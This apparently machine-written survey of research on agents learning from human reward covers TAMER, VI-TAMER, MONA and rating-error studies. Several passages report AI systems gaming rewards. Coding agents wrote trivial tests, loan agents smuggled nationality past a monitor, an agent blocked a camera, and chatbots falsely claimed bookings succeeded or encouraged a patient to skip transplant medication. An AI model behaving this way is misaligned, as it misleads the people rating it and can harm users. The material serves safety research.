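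With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the car using up its 400 steps in every one of the last 500 attempts. With γ = 0.99, the same happened with 18 of them. Yet with all 19 models, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each went round roughly the same circuit of positions and speeds.

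Many of these agents drove well early on, but abruptly got worse and stopped reaching the top once they learned how to earn the most reward. This is the clearest case so far of an agent achieving its learning objective while failing at the task.

However, these ratings came from people who had been teaching a myopic agent. Trainers adapt to the agent they are teaching, and someone who saw the car circling might have started to punish it. Knox and Stone therefore ran another experiment in which people taught far-sighted agents live.

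### VI-TAMER

For live training, the agent had to plan with a reward model that changed every time someone pressed a key. Knox and Stone built an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which runs two processes side by side. One is TAMER's method of assigning credit and fitting the reward model Ĥ. The other is value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly sweeps through every state s and resets its value to

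V(s) ← the highest, over all actions a, of [Ĥ(s, a) + γ × (average V of the next state)]

When the agent has to act, it takes the action for which the bracket is largest.

Suppose a trainer has given +1 for the step into the goal and nothing for any other step, and the episode ends at the goal. All values start at zero. A sweep gives the cell beside the goal a value of 1, then its neighbour gets 0.99, the next cell 0.98, and so on. The agent can follow these rising values to the goal from far away, although the trainer has rated only one step. With γ = 0, every cell except the one beside the goal would stay at zero.

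The task was a maze with 30 cells, in which the shortest route from start to goal took 19 steps. A simulated robot frog moved one cell every 0.8 seconds, and VI-TAMER made about 40 sweeps between moves. When the ratings changed, it therefore came close to the best plan for them within a few steps. Knox and Stone used VI-TAMER for this speed, so that if an agent failed, they could blame the learning objective rather than poor planning.

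VI-TAMER requires the agent to know in advance where each action leads, and there must be few enough states to sweep through all of them. Many tasks do not meet these two conditions. Unlike the original TAMER, VI-TAMER counted a step without a rating in the maze as an example of zero reward.

### Live trainers in an episodic maze

Knox and Stone randomly assigned Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to train agents with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and kept the data from 42 people. The workers first steered the frog to the water themselves and then had a practice session. During training, they pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, and these ratings were the agent's only reward. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or after 300 steps.

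Performance fell as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to arrive all five times than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not significant, with ten people in one group and eight in the other.

At each value of γ, Knox and Stone found a threshold in the trainers' ratios of positive to negative reward. No agent above the threshold ever reached the goal, while every agent below it did so at least once. The threshold fell as γ rose. Trainers adapted to some extent, as all those with myopic agents gave mostly positive reward, while most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the reward key had little effect on the robot and that only the punishment key worked.

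This adaptation seldom removed the loops. Because the maze is small, Knox and Stone could search each person's final reward model for positive circuits, and they found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. With any of those 35, an agent that maximised its total reward at γ = 1 would never reach the goal. Half of the people who had given mostly negative reward had still created a positive circuit.

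A trainer could solve the problem by only punishing, since the agent would hurry to end the episode, but Knox and Stone rejected this as a general rule. It works only if every way of ending the episode is a success, and it prevents the trainer from showing which endings she wants.

### Sending the agent back to the start

Their better remedy was a continuing version of the maze, in which the agent treats reaching the water as an ordinary step that takes it back to the start, so it can keep earning reward. The trainer sees the same task as before. In the numerical example, following the path for ever is now worth 100 at γ = 0.99, while the loop is worth 50.

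The reason this works is that a constant amount of extra generosity no longer changes which plan is best. Take a stricter trainer whose ratings are all 1 lower, so that she gives 0 for each step of the path and −0.5 for each step of the loop. At γ = 0.99:

| | Loop | Path, episodic | Path, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trainer | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous trainer (+1 on every step) | 50 | 9.6 | 100 |

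In the continuing task, the extra +1 adds 100 to every plan, so the path stays ahead by 50. In the episodic task, it adds 100 to the loop but only 9.6 to the path, because the path ends after ten steps. The remedy still requires the trainer to rate the route to the goal more highly per step than the loop. It would not help the trainers in Ho and colleagues' study who praised their dog for stepping onto any path tile in either direction.

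Knox and Stone first presented VI-TAMER's continuing-task results in 2013, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. They repeated the maze experiment with 107 people. Agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, and those with γ = 1 had the lowest. The low rate at γ = 1 is unsurprising, because in a task without end every plan with a positive average reward has an infinite total. The differences among the four values below 1 were not significant. The earlier link between heavy praise and failure disappeared, and for γ up to 0.9 the more successful agents had more generous trainers.

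According to Knox and Stone, the γ = 0.99 group was the first successful case of people training a far-sighted agent with live ratings. It is slightly awkward to compare with the episodic experiment, because the two ran at different times with different workers. A later study assigned people to both versions at once, in a maze that also had a pit near the start. VI-TAMER agents with γ = 0.99 were far more likely to reach the goal ten times in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001).

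### What far-sighted agents learned about the goal

Knox and Stone looked for a difference in what agents learned with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99, because if the two worked about equally well, a designer might as well choose the simpler one. A myopic agent (γ = 0) can store only which action the trainer likes in each state. A far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) can also store where the goal is, if the trainer's ratings contain this information. They may not, since a trainer who gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one is describing only a route.

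Researchers took the agents that had reached the goal five times in training and started each one from ten cells off the best route, which some of the agents might never have visited. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the goal from all ten cells within 100 steps, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Agents with different discount factors may have explored the maze to different extents during training, which could account for part of this result.

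In a harder test, the researchers blocked the route two cells before the goal, so the agent had to abandon the path it had learned and find a longer one without any new ratings. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 succeeded, compared with one of 12 with γ = 1, one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower value. A myopic agent has almost no information to help it find another route, because its model ranks the actions in each cell and contains no separate information about the water. Knox and Stone took these results to suggest that an agent could eventually find a much better policy than its trainer had in mind.

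### When the agent plans only near its own position

A larger task has too many states to update every one. Most reinforcement learning algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent, which normally helps because the agent is likely to need those states. To see how this would affect learning from ratings, Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER. It simulates sequences of up to 40 steps from the agent's current cell and updates the values of the actions along them, rather than updating the whole maze.

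With γ = 0.99 and a continuing task, agents with full sweeps first reached the goal after a median of 70 steps, compared with 250 for agents with local updates. The local version made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone calculated that even sixteen times as many would have let it search exhaustively less than two moves further ahead.

The proposed cause is again positive ratings, but through a different mechanism. Every cell's value starts at zero. The trainer's praise raises the values of cells near the agent as it updates them, while distant cells stay at zero. Familiar cells therefore look better than unfamiliar ones, so the agent turns back towards them and updates them again. It needs ratings from near the goal to learn that the goal is worth reaching, but it can get those ratings only by going there. Maps of the learned values fitted this explanation, with many distant cells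 never updated.

Starting the predictions above zero would make unfamiliar cells more attractive. But if the starting values are too high, the agent explores everything, ignores the trainer's feedback, and exhausts her. Knox and Stone suggested starting near the average rating instead, but did not test it.

Making the task continuing helped these local agents less, and overall they did about equally badly in both versions. Of the agents that found the shortest route early on, 7 of 9 in the episodic version later went back to a worse one, compared with 4 of 11 in the continuing version, a difference that could be due to chance. In Mountain Car, where the learning algorithm also favours nearby states, the continuing version improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. Agents in that version still did steadily worse as γ rose above 0.7, and very badly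 above 0.9.

In the episodic version of the maze with a pit, agents with local updates were significantly more likely to reach the goal ten times than agents with full sweeps. Both had γ = 0.99, so the best policy under their learning objective was to repeat any circuit with a large enough positive reward. Knox and Stone suspect that the worse planners often failed to find such a circuit. A better optimiser can therefore do more harm than a worse one when the learning objective is wrong.

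### What Knox and Stone recommend

They advise that whenever a trainer might want to teach a task with a goal, the agent should either be myopic or treat the task as continuing, even if people naturally think of it as a series of separate attempts. For present applications they recommend myopic learning, because most real tasks are too large for full sweeps. They recommend far-sighted learning for research, where they expect the greatest gains.

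The evidence comes from two small tasks and one way of giving ratings. Knox and Stone caution that other keys, instructions, algorithms or tasks might give different results. Ho and colleagues' experiments with the virtual dog, which used different tasks and ratings, at least support the warning about adding up praise in episodic tasks. The case for long horizons is narrower, because only one algorithm succeeded with them and it knew the whole maze in advance.

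### MONA: leaving the foresight to the overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for safety reasons. In *MONA*, they wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless sets up an undeserved reward later. Punishing such hacks works only if someone can recognise them.

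MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards have no influence on the choice. In practice, the researchers cut each recorded episode into episodes of a single step and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning to them.

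Like MONA, TAMER relies on the person giving ratings to consider later consequences. In MONA, this is meant to remove any reason for the agent to prepare a hack. Suppose an agent could disable a sensor now and collect a false reward ten steps later. An ordinary agent would learn to do this because the later reward reinforces the earlier action. A MONA agent would learn it only if disabling the sensor looked useful to the overseer at the time. The overseer does not have to spot the plan, as long as she rates the preparatory step lower than honest work.

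### Three tests without human raters

Farquhar and colleagues say that approval could come from people's scores, but in each of their experimental settings, programs or other AI models supplied the reward instead.

| Setting | What the agent should do | The hack | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a coding problem, then code that solves it | Write trivial tests, then code that passes only those | A fixed language model scores the tests; a program runs the code |
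| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary | A fixed language model penalises mentions of nationality; decisions must match stored labels |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid | Block a camera with one box, then push both into the hole | A programmed reward plus values computed from an ideal policy |

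The agents in the coding and loan settings were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In those settings, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward influenced how the first step was trained.

In the coding task, the ordinary agent began to cheat openly after about 500 training steps. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the model to behave like a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They think this affected learning in subtle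 ways.

In the loan data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher without ever triggering the penalty. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 both before and after the swap.

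In Camera Dropbox, the camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall into the hole, so an agent can score twice only if it blocks the view first. The researchers used value iteration, as in VI-TAMER, and varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. With good approval, an agent that planned one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. They could often still find a horizon that was long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn to block the camera.

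### Approval that depends on results

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the language model's opinion of the summary with a measured result. A separate, fixed model made a decision from each summary, and the approval the first agent received depended on whether that decision was correct. The hack returned even though the agent was still myopic, as it learned to pass the nationality to the fixed model without the monitor detecting it.

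Many human trainers also wait to see the result before giving a rating, as *Deep TAMER*'s trainers did in bowling. This helped the agent, because the goal in bowling is to knock down pins and the agent cannot fake how many fall. Waiting for the result would be risky in a task where the agent can influence how the result looks.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's co-authors, why the MONA agent in the coding experiment did not write trivial tests. The language model that scored the tests was instructed to check whether they were valid and correct, and a trivial test can be both. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers this kind of scoring realistic, since a human would find ten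 identical tests strange. If so, the result depended partly on how the model scored thoroughness, as well as on the short horizon.

Filan also asked him about an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who approves an action has to imagine where it will lead, and she can be wrong. A myopic agent would then learn to take actions that make the imagined future look good, which can involve long-term planning. *MONA* accepts part of this objection. It proves that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. MONA therefore does not prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply or writing code that lists the expected answer to each test.

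### The cost in performance, and a follow-up

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies whose value she can't see. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it.

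How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the approval. If r_A equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the MONA agent's choices are optimal. If it equals the value under a human expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, because at every step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning will normally earn more measured reward than MONA in either case. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people might not understand.

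*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval that was learned instead of computed from an ideal policy, but that still did not come from humans. Two simple classifiers, trained on sampled play, predicted how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the predictions served as approval.

| | Hacked the camera | Did the task as intended |
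|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ordinary and ideal-approval figures come from the original team's released data. The agent with learned approval trained for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. This agent never hacked the camera, but it also failed at the task most of the time, and it had little chance to cheat when it could barely push a box into a hole. Heath notes that longer training might produce either the intended behaviour or the hack.

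## How fast agents learn from human reward

Researchers have measured how many trials human ratings save in a handful of games and simulated robot tasks. Agents trained on these ratings usually perform well early in training, but the apparent size of their advantage depends heavily on what the researchers counted and which method they chose for comparison.

### Tetris: a fast start and a low ceiling

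Knox and Stone compared their nine trainers' agents with published results for programs that had learned Tetris from the game's own score.

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines per game at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
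| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

None of the methods the table compares with the human-trained agents cleared more than 5 lines in its third game. But the genetic algorithm, which produces new policies from the best of the old ones, eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines per game as the human-trained agents.

Measuring the strongest methods at game 3 is unfair to them. They play as many as 500 games before they change a policy, probably because luck with the pieces makes any single game a poor test, so their score in game 3 reflects only their starting policy.

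Knox and Stone's own notes narrow the lead further. An earlier version of the relational method cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its designers rejected it because its performance soon fell. Policy iteration began with hand-written weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game, which seems to conflict with the "about 0" in the table. (It also clears several thousand lines after about 50 games in the text, but 1,500 in the table.) After three games, the human-trained agents still cleared more lines than the best rival, but only about 50% more, rather than thirteen times as many.

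With only nine trainers, one agent's score can also change the average a lot. In game 9, one agent cleared 809 lines, which added 90 lines to the group's mean.

### Mountain Car: a rival that caught up

In the car-driving task, Knox and Stone compared the TAMER agents with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, which they ran themselves. Sarsa(λ) learned from an environment reward of −1 per time step and used the same features as the TAMER agents. They tuned one version to collect the most reward over its first 3 episodes and another over its first 20. To tune each version, they varied one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated this at least fifty times.

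On average, the 19 trainers' agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, and then the two were about level. This early lead kept their total reward since the start above that of both versions for all 20 episodes.

This test is much fairer than the Tetris table, and the win was much smaller. But both sides' counts leave out some runs. Sarsa's 20 episodes exclude the many runs used to tune it, and someone facing a new task would not have the tuned settings. Knox and Stone treated each human trainer's first run as practice and reported only the second and third.

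Whether agents beat Sarsa could depend on who trained them. Agents taught by the best five trainers beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Knox and Stone sorted the trainers by their results, so luck will have widened that gap. Lack of technical training was no obvious handicap, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other 15 or marginally better.

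### Atari Bowling: a quarter of an hour

In *Deep TAMER*, the agents' average bowling score passed their trainers' average after 7 minutes of training. After 15 minutes and roughly 1,000 ratings per agent, it passed the score of a professional game tester, which Atari researchers use as a human benchmark. By then, each agent had made about 18,000 decisions.

Two standard algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the game score in the same time. According to *Deep TAMER*, they still failed after 50 to 100 million steps, thousands of times as much play. Several such algorithms, with training times on the order of days, had published scores of 35 to 70 out of a possible 270.

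Six of the nine agents clearly beat their trainers. This is less impressive because each trainer's average came from just two games, so the agents were being compared with people who had barely started playing. The scores also fluctuated during training, so the exact minute at which the average passed a given level doesn't mean much.

The comparison with standard algorithms is out of date. In 2020, DeepMind researchers reported that their program Agent57, which had no human trainer, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, including Bowling. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore now learn Bowling, but Agent57 needed billions of frames of play, and the 15 minutes people need to teach the game is still very fast.

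### Museum visitors from 6 to 72

*A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) tested TAMER on a far larger and more varied group. The study recruited 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train an agent to play Infinite Mario, a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. The agents learned only from key presses.

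In the Mario game, finishing a level earns 100 points, collecting a coin or killing a monster earns 1, and dying loses 10. When Li trained agents on the first level himself, they reached 120 points in 12 episodes. A Sarsa agent needed about 500 episodes to do as well, and a more elaborate version of Sarsa needed about 50. Agents trained by visitors averaged less than 60 points in test games, so Li's speed was not typical of the public. The visitors' agents did worse partly because some trainers, after a while, tried to get Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earn no points, and the scores fell.

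Li and colleagues also tested whether competition helps. Some visitors saw a leaderboard with the scores of family members or friends training agents beside them. Others were told that their facial expressions would count as ratings, although only the keys did. Among people told to use only the keys, those with a leaderboard rated more time steps (p = 0.05), but the effect was small. Their agents also scored higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

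The overall effect of competition in the 2015 figures (r = 0.04) is so weak that a designer could ignore it. The paper nevertheless concludes that competition leads people to train better agents. A later analysis of the same data, which first sorted the agents by the level they usually reached, did find a significant benefit, mostly among the best trainers.

### Fifty trainers, with and without environment reward

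*Deep TAMER* left open whether its fast learning would carry over to other games. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) had 50 people train a version of Deep TAMER that can choose from a continuous range of actions, with their ratings as its only reward. Training lasted 5 minutes in a modified Bowling and 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Two standard algorithms learned from environment reward for the same length of time.

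Agents trained by the 15 people who did best on a set of cognitive tests finished about 10 points ahead of the standard algorithms in Bowling. They also learned faster in the treasure hunt, but did no better in hide-and-seek. Zhang and colleagues drew similar conclusions from the results for all 50 people, and took the hide-and-seek result to mean that the method has trouble with more complex tasks. Their version of Bowling is easier to teach than the Atari original because the agent only picks a starting position, a point at which to steer and a direction.

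*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested its mixture of ratings and environment reward on the same three games, with 10 minutes of live ratings and 10 more minutes of ratings from the reward model. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, the agent trained on the mixture had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without ratings, and it matched the standard algorithms in half the training time. It also did far better than the agent that learned from ratings alone.

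These results support adding ratings to an environment reward. They give weaker support for using ratings alone, since the ratings-only agent fell well behind the mixture in both harder games. In Bowling, all the methods in *GUIDE* scored about the same, which casts some doubt on the 10-point lead in *CREW*. Both studies scored each saved Bowling agent on a single game of ten rolls.

### Two results from 2025 and 2026

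Pref-GUIDE, which improved on GUIDE in 2025, is also a mixture. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained agents on ratings alone, in two simulated robot tasks. Seven people rated clips of Reacher, an arm that must move its tip to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing.

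Using their method, R4, the researchers fitted a reward model to 100 of each person's ratings and then trained new agents on it. These agents learned faster and behaved better by the end than agents trained on the same ratings with an older method (p < 0.006). In Hopper, the average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method.

This shows that R4 makes better use of a given set of ratings. The experiment did not compare ratings with live training or with demonstrations. The clips also came from an agent that had trained on environment reward, for 1,000 episodes in Reacher and 1,500 in Hopper, so people saw everything from immediate falls to several hops in a row. An untrained agent might not have hopped for a long time, and until it did, people could not have rewarded it for hopping.

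### What to count

A learning curve plots an agent's success against the time or effort spent on training it. Success has to mean doing the trainer's task, not just collecting reward, since the circling cars also collected plenty of reward. Researchers can summarise the curve by reporting the agent's performance at a fixed time or how long it takes to reach a chosen score, though the second result depends on the score they choose. The total reward since the start, or the area under the curve, reflects both early progress and final performance.

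Studies measure the human effort needed for training in different ways. Knox and Stone counted games and episodes, *Deep TAMER* counted minutes, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* fixed the number of ratings. Counting ratings is also common in robotics. Of the 20 studies in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, eight reported how many pieces of feedback people gave, more than reported any other measure of feedback. But some ratings are more informative than others. In the review's virtual-reality experiment, ratings that people gave at times they chose reflected how safe they felt around a robot better than ratings the system requested.

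Which of two agents learns faster can depend on the unit used to measure speed. In a hypothetical example, two agents learn the same simulated task from ratings alone and reach the same score. One person rates her agent live as it plays. Another rates short recorded clips, and his agent then practises alone in the simulator.

| | Live ratings | Rated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes the agent plays | 12 | 2,000 |
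| Practice for the trainer | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Watching and rating | 12 episodes × 2 minutes = 24 minutes | 90 clips × 10 seconds = 15 minutes |
| Total human time | 34 minutes | 18 minutes |

Live training is more than 150 times faster measured in episodes, but it takes almost twice as much human time. On a real robot that someone has to watch and restart, the alternative's 2,000 two-minute episodes would take 67 hours of that person's time, so live training would be faster by both measures.

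The same problem affects any comparison with an agent that learns from environment reward, since that agent can train without a person present. In *GUIDE*, the two kinds of agent trained for the same amount of time, but only the human-guided agent needed a person, for the first 10 minutes. A full comparison would also count the time someone spent writing and testing the environment reward, which none of these experiments measured.

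### What the agent and the trainer start with

Each experiment gave its agents some help in advance, and most also used human time that the headline figures leave out.

| Experiment | Reward | What the agent started with | Human time outside the headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Ratings only | Hand-made features and the board after each move | Two practice runs |
| Mountain Car | Ratings only | Hand-designed features | Driving the car, then one practice run |
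| Atari Bowling | Ratings only | An encoder trained on random play | Two games, then 10 minutes of practice |
| Infinite Mario | Ratings only | Hand-made features | No practice |
| *CREW* | Ratings only | Screen images | Instruction videos |
| *GUIDE* | Ratings and environment reward | Screen images | No earlier training in the tasks |
| R4 | Ratings only | Clips from an agent trained on environment reward | Practice clips, plus 15 to 59 further ratings |

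Practice makes the largest difference in Tetris. The third game in Knox and Stone's table is the third game of each person's third agent. Non-specialists were told to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training, and the AI students could practise for as long as they liked. Between practice sessions, Knox and Stone also gave trainers advice, such as rewarding a move heavily when the agent finally makes it. Leaving practice out of the training time is reasonable if one person will train many agents, because she has to learn the skill only once, but for an owner who will train one robot, practice is part of the time it takes.

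Deep TAMER's head start matters more in the Bowling comparison, because it began with a trained encoder while Double DQN and A3C had to learn what to look for as they trained. Giving all three the same encoder would have been a fairer test and would have shown how much of Deep TAMER's speed came from the ratings. It probably would not have closed the gap, since Double DQN and A3C still failed with thousands of times as much play.

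Robot researchers often train a working policy before they collect any ratings. The scoping review lists five studies that did this. These agents may need very few ratings, but the ratings only adjust a skill the agents already have.

### How much trainers differ

An average over trainers can hide that some of them fail, so *GUIDE* reports the share of people whose agents had reached a given score by a given time. That share is more useful than a mean to someone about to train one agent. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, more people reached each milestone with GUIDE than with the ratings-only agent, and in Bowling the two were close.

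Some differences between trainers are predictable. In *CREW*, people who did better on tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes also trained better agents in the treasure hunt, and people with faster reflexes trained better agents in hide-and-seek. Quick reactions probably helped because the hider moves, so a late rating is more likely to be applied to the wrong action. *GUIDE* reports a similar link between test results and training success, but gives a Pearson correlation of 7.522, which must be a mistake because the coefficient cannot be greater than 1.

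Such differences are hard to see in small groups. Zhang and colleagues found that most earlier studies of live training had fewer than ten participants, often including the system's designers. In the scoping review, ten of the 20 robot studies were pilots with fewer than 25 people. The larger studies did not recruit the kinds of people who would use the robots.

### When the trainer is a program

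Many claims about learning speed come from experiments without human raters. In the main experiments of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a program rated each clip by sorting its environment return into a bin, such as low, middle or high. With these ratings, the paper's method, R4, learned significantly faster than all four rival methods in three of six robot tasks.

An agent trained on simulated ratings learns from a coarser form of the environment reward. The program that produces the ratings does not get tired, react late or raise its standards, and its ratings always agree with the score that researchers use to judge the result. Simulated ratings are useful for comparing algorithms cheaply under identical conditions, but they cannot show how fast a person could teach the agent. Zhang and colleagues included simulated trainers in *CREW* but recommended them only for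 debugging, partly because a new real-world task would not come with one.

The difference a real person makes seems to depend on the set-up. It was small for R4, whose raters could replay each clip and skip any they were unsure about. In the live games in *CREW* and *GUIDE*, a programmed trainer rewarded the agent for exploring until it could see its target and then for getting closer. Zhang and colleagues treated the programmed trainer's results as the upper limit for a human trainer, and their best human trainers came closer to that limit than the group as a whole. The voting version of Pref-GUIDE later exceeded it.

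Researchers still do not routinely test their algorithms with people other than themselves. The same is true in the neighbouring field of learning from preferences. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of that field's research between 2012 and 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with anyone but the researchers.

### Early speed and final performance

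Knox and Stone concluded in 2009 that agents trained on human reward learn a good policy in very few trials, while well-tuned agents that learn from environment reward reach a higher peak after many more. Later results mostly fit this, except in Atari Bowling, where human-trained agents were ahead both early in training and at their peak until standard algorithms improved.

Whether fast learning or high final performance matters more depends on how long the agent will be used and how much harm a bad attempt does. If a human-trained Tetris agent clears 65.89 lines in every game, it clears about 660 lines over ten games, while the genetic algorithm clears almost none. Over 3,000 games, the human-trained agent clears about 198,000 lines. At its peak, the genetic algorithm clears nearly three times that number in a single game. The 3,000 poor games before that peak use only electricity, so the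 genetic algorithm is the obvious choice for Tetris. It would be unacceptable for a task in which each poor attempt crashed a car.

Human reward can also lose its advantage as training goes on. After two minutes of ratings, GUIDE's agents explored the treasure maze more efficiently than agents without a trainer, but by the end of training the two groups explored about equally well. A trainer can help an agent learn to look round corners sooner, but that help gives no further advantage once the other agents have learned to do the same.

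Knox and Stone proposed relying mainly on human reward at first and on environment reward for the final improvements. GUIDE does something similar by adding the two together throughout. Both approaches need an environment reward. Where nobody can write one, the trainer's ratings must guide late improvements as well as early ones, even though the last faults are the hardest for her to see.

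## When higher ratings stop meaning better work

An agent that learns from human reward alone cannot tell when people start giving high ratings for something other than good work, so it produces more of whatever earns those ratings. Being myopic helps an agent avoid positive circuits, but does not protect it when the ratings are wrong.

### Five sources of error

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. The chatbots' conversations illustrate several ways a rating can fail to reflect the quality of a chatbot's work.

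Sometimes the rater cannot see the information needed to judge the work. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a restaurant table. The booking system returns an error that only the chatbot receives, and the chatbot replies that the table is reserved. The user gives a high rating, which is reasonable given the evidence she has.

A rater can also have all the evidence and still judge wrongly. Someone with three minutes to check an answer against a long article may accept a quotation that doesn't support the answer.

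Other ratings come before the outcome is known. In one simulated conversation, a transplant patient asks whether she can skip a dose of the drug that stops her body rejecting the organ. The chatbot encourages her, she skips it, and she reports feeling wonderful. Any damage to the organ would show up long after she has rated the conversation.

The agent may also influence the rater. After failing to book film festival tickets, one chatbot did not mention the error and instead suggested that watching so many subtitles might be tiring. A user who loses interest in the tickets has no reason to mind that the booking failed, so her rating accurately reflects her opinion even though the chatbot has changed it.

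Finally, a reward model that stands in for the rater may score unfamiliar behaviour wrongly. Suppose people have rated answers of 50 to 300 words and preferred the longer ones. Their ratings contain no information about answers of 3,000 words, but a linear reward model will score such an answer higher than any they rated. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite a similar case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Researchers built a reward model from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, and the language model they trained on it wrote long answers of lower quality.

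The right fix depends on why higher ratings stopped meaning better work. Averaging over more raters removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it wouldn't remove the hidden booking error, because every user would miss it. New ratings of very long answers would correct the reward model, but new ratings from transplant patients would repeat the old mistake unless someone asked them months later.

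### Picking the best-rated of a hundred

Ratings can overstate quality even when no rater is biased. Let

rating = true quality + error

where quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the rating is then 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the best-rated of 100 outputs has an expected rating of 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that rating on average. The output's expected true quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

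| Outputs to choose from | Expected rating of the best-rated | Its expected true quality | Expected quality of the truly best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The rating errors average zero over all the outputs. Among the highest-rated outputs they are positive on average, because selecting for high ratings also selects for errors that raise the rating. Training an agent to earn high ratings repeats a similar selection many times.

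In this example the ratings overstate quality, but selecting by rating still improves the outputs, since each row has better outputs than the one above it. Noisier ratings reduce this improvement without reversing it. If the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of quality, the best-rated of 100 outputs has an expected rating of 7.93 and an expected quality of 0.79.

### Heavy tails and errors made on purpose

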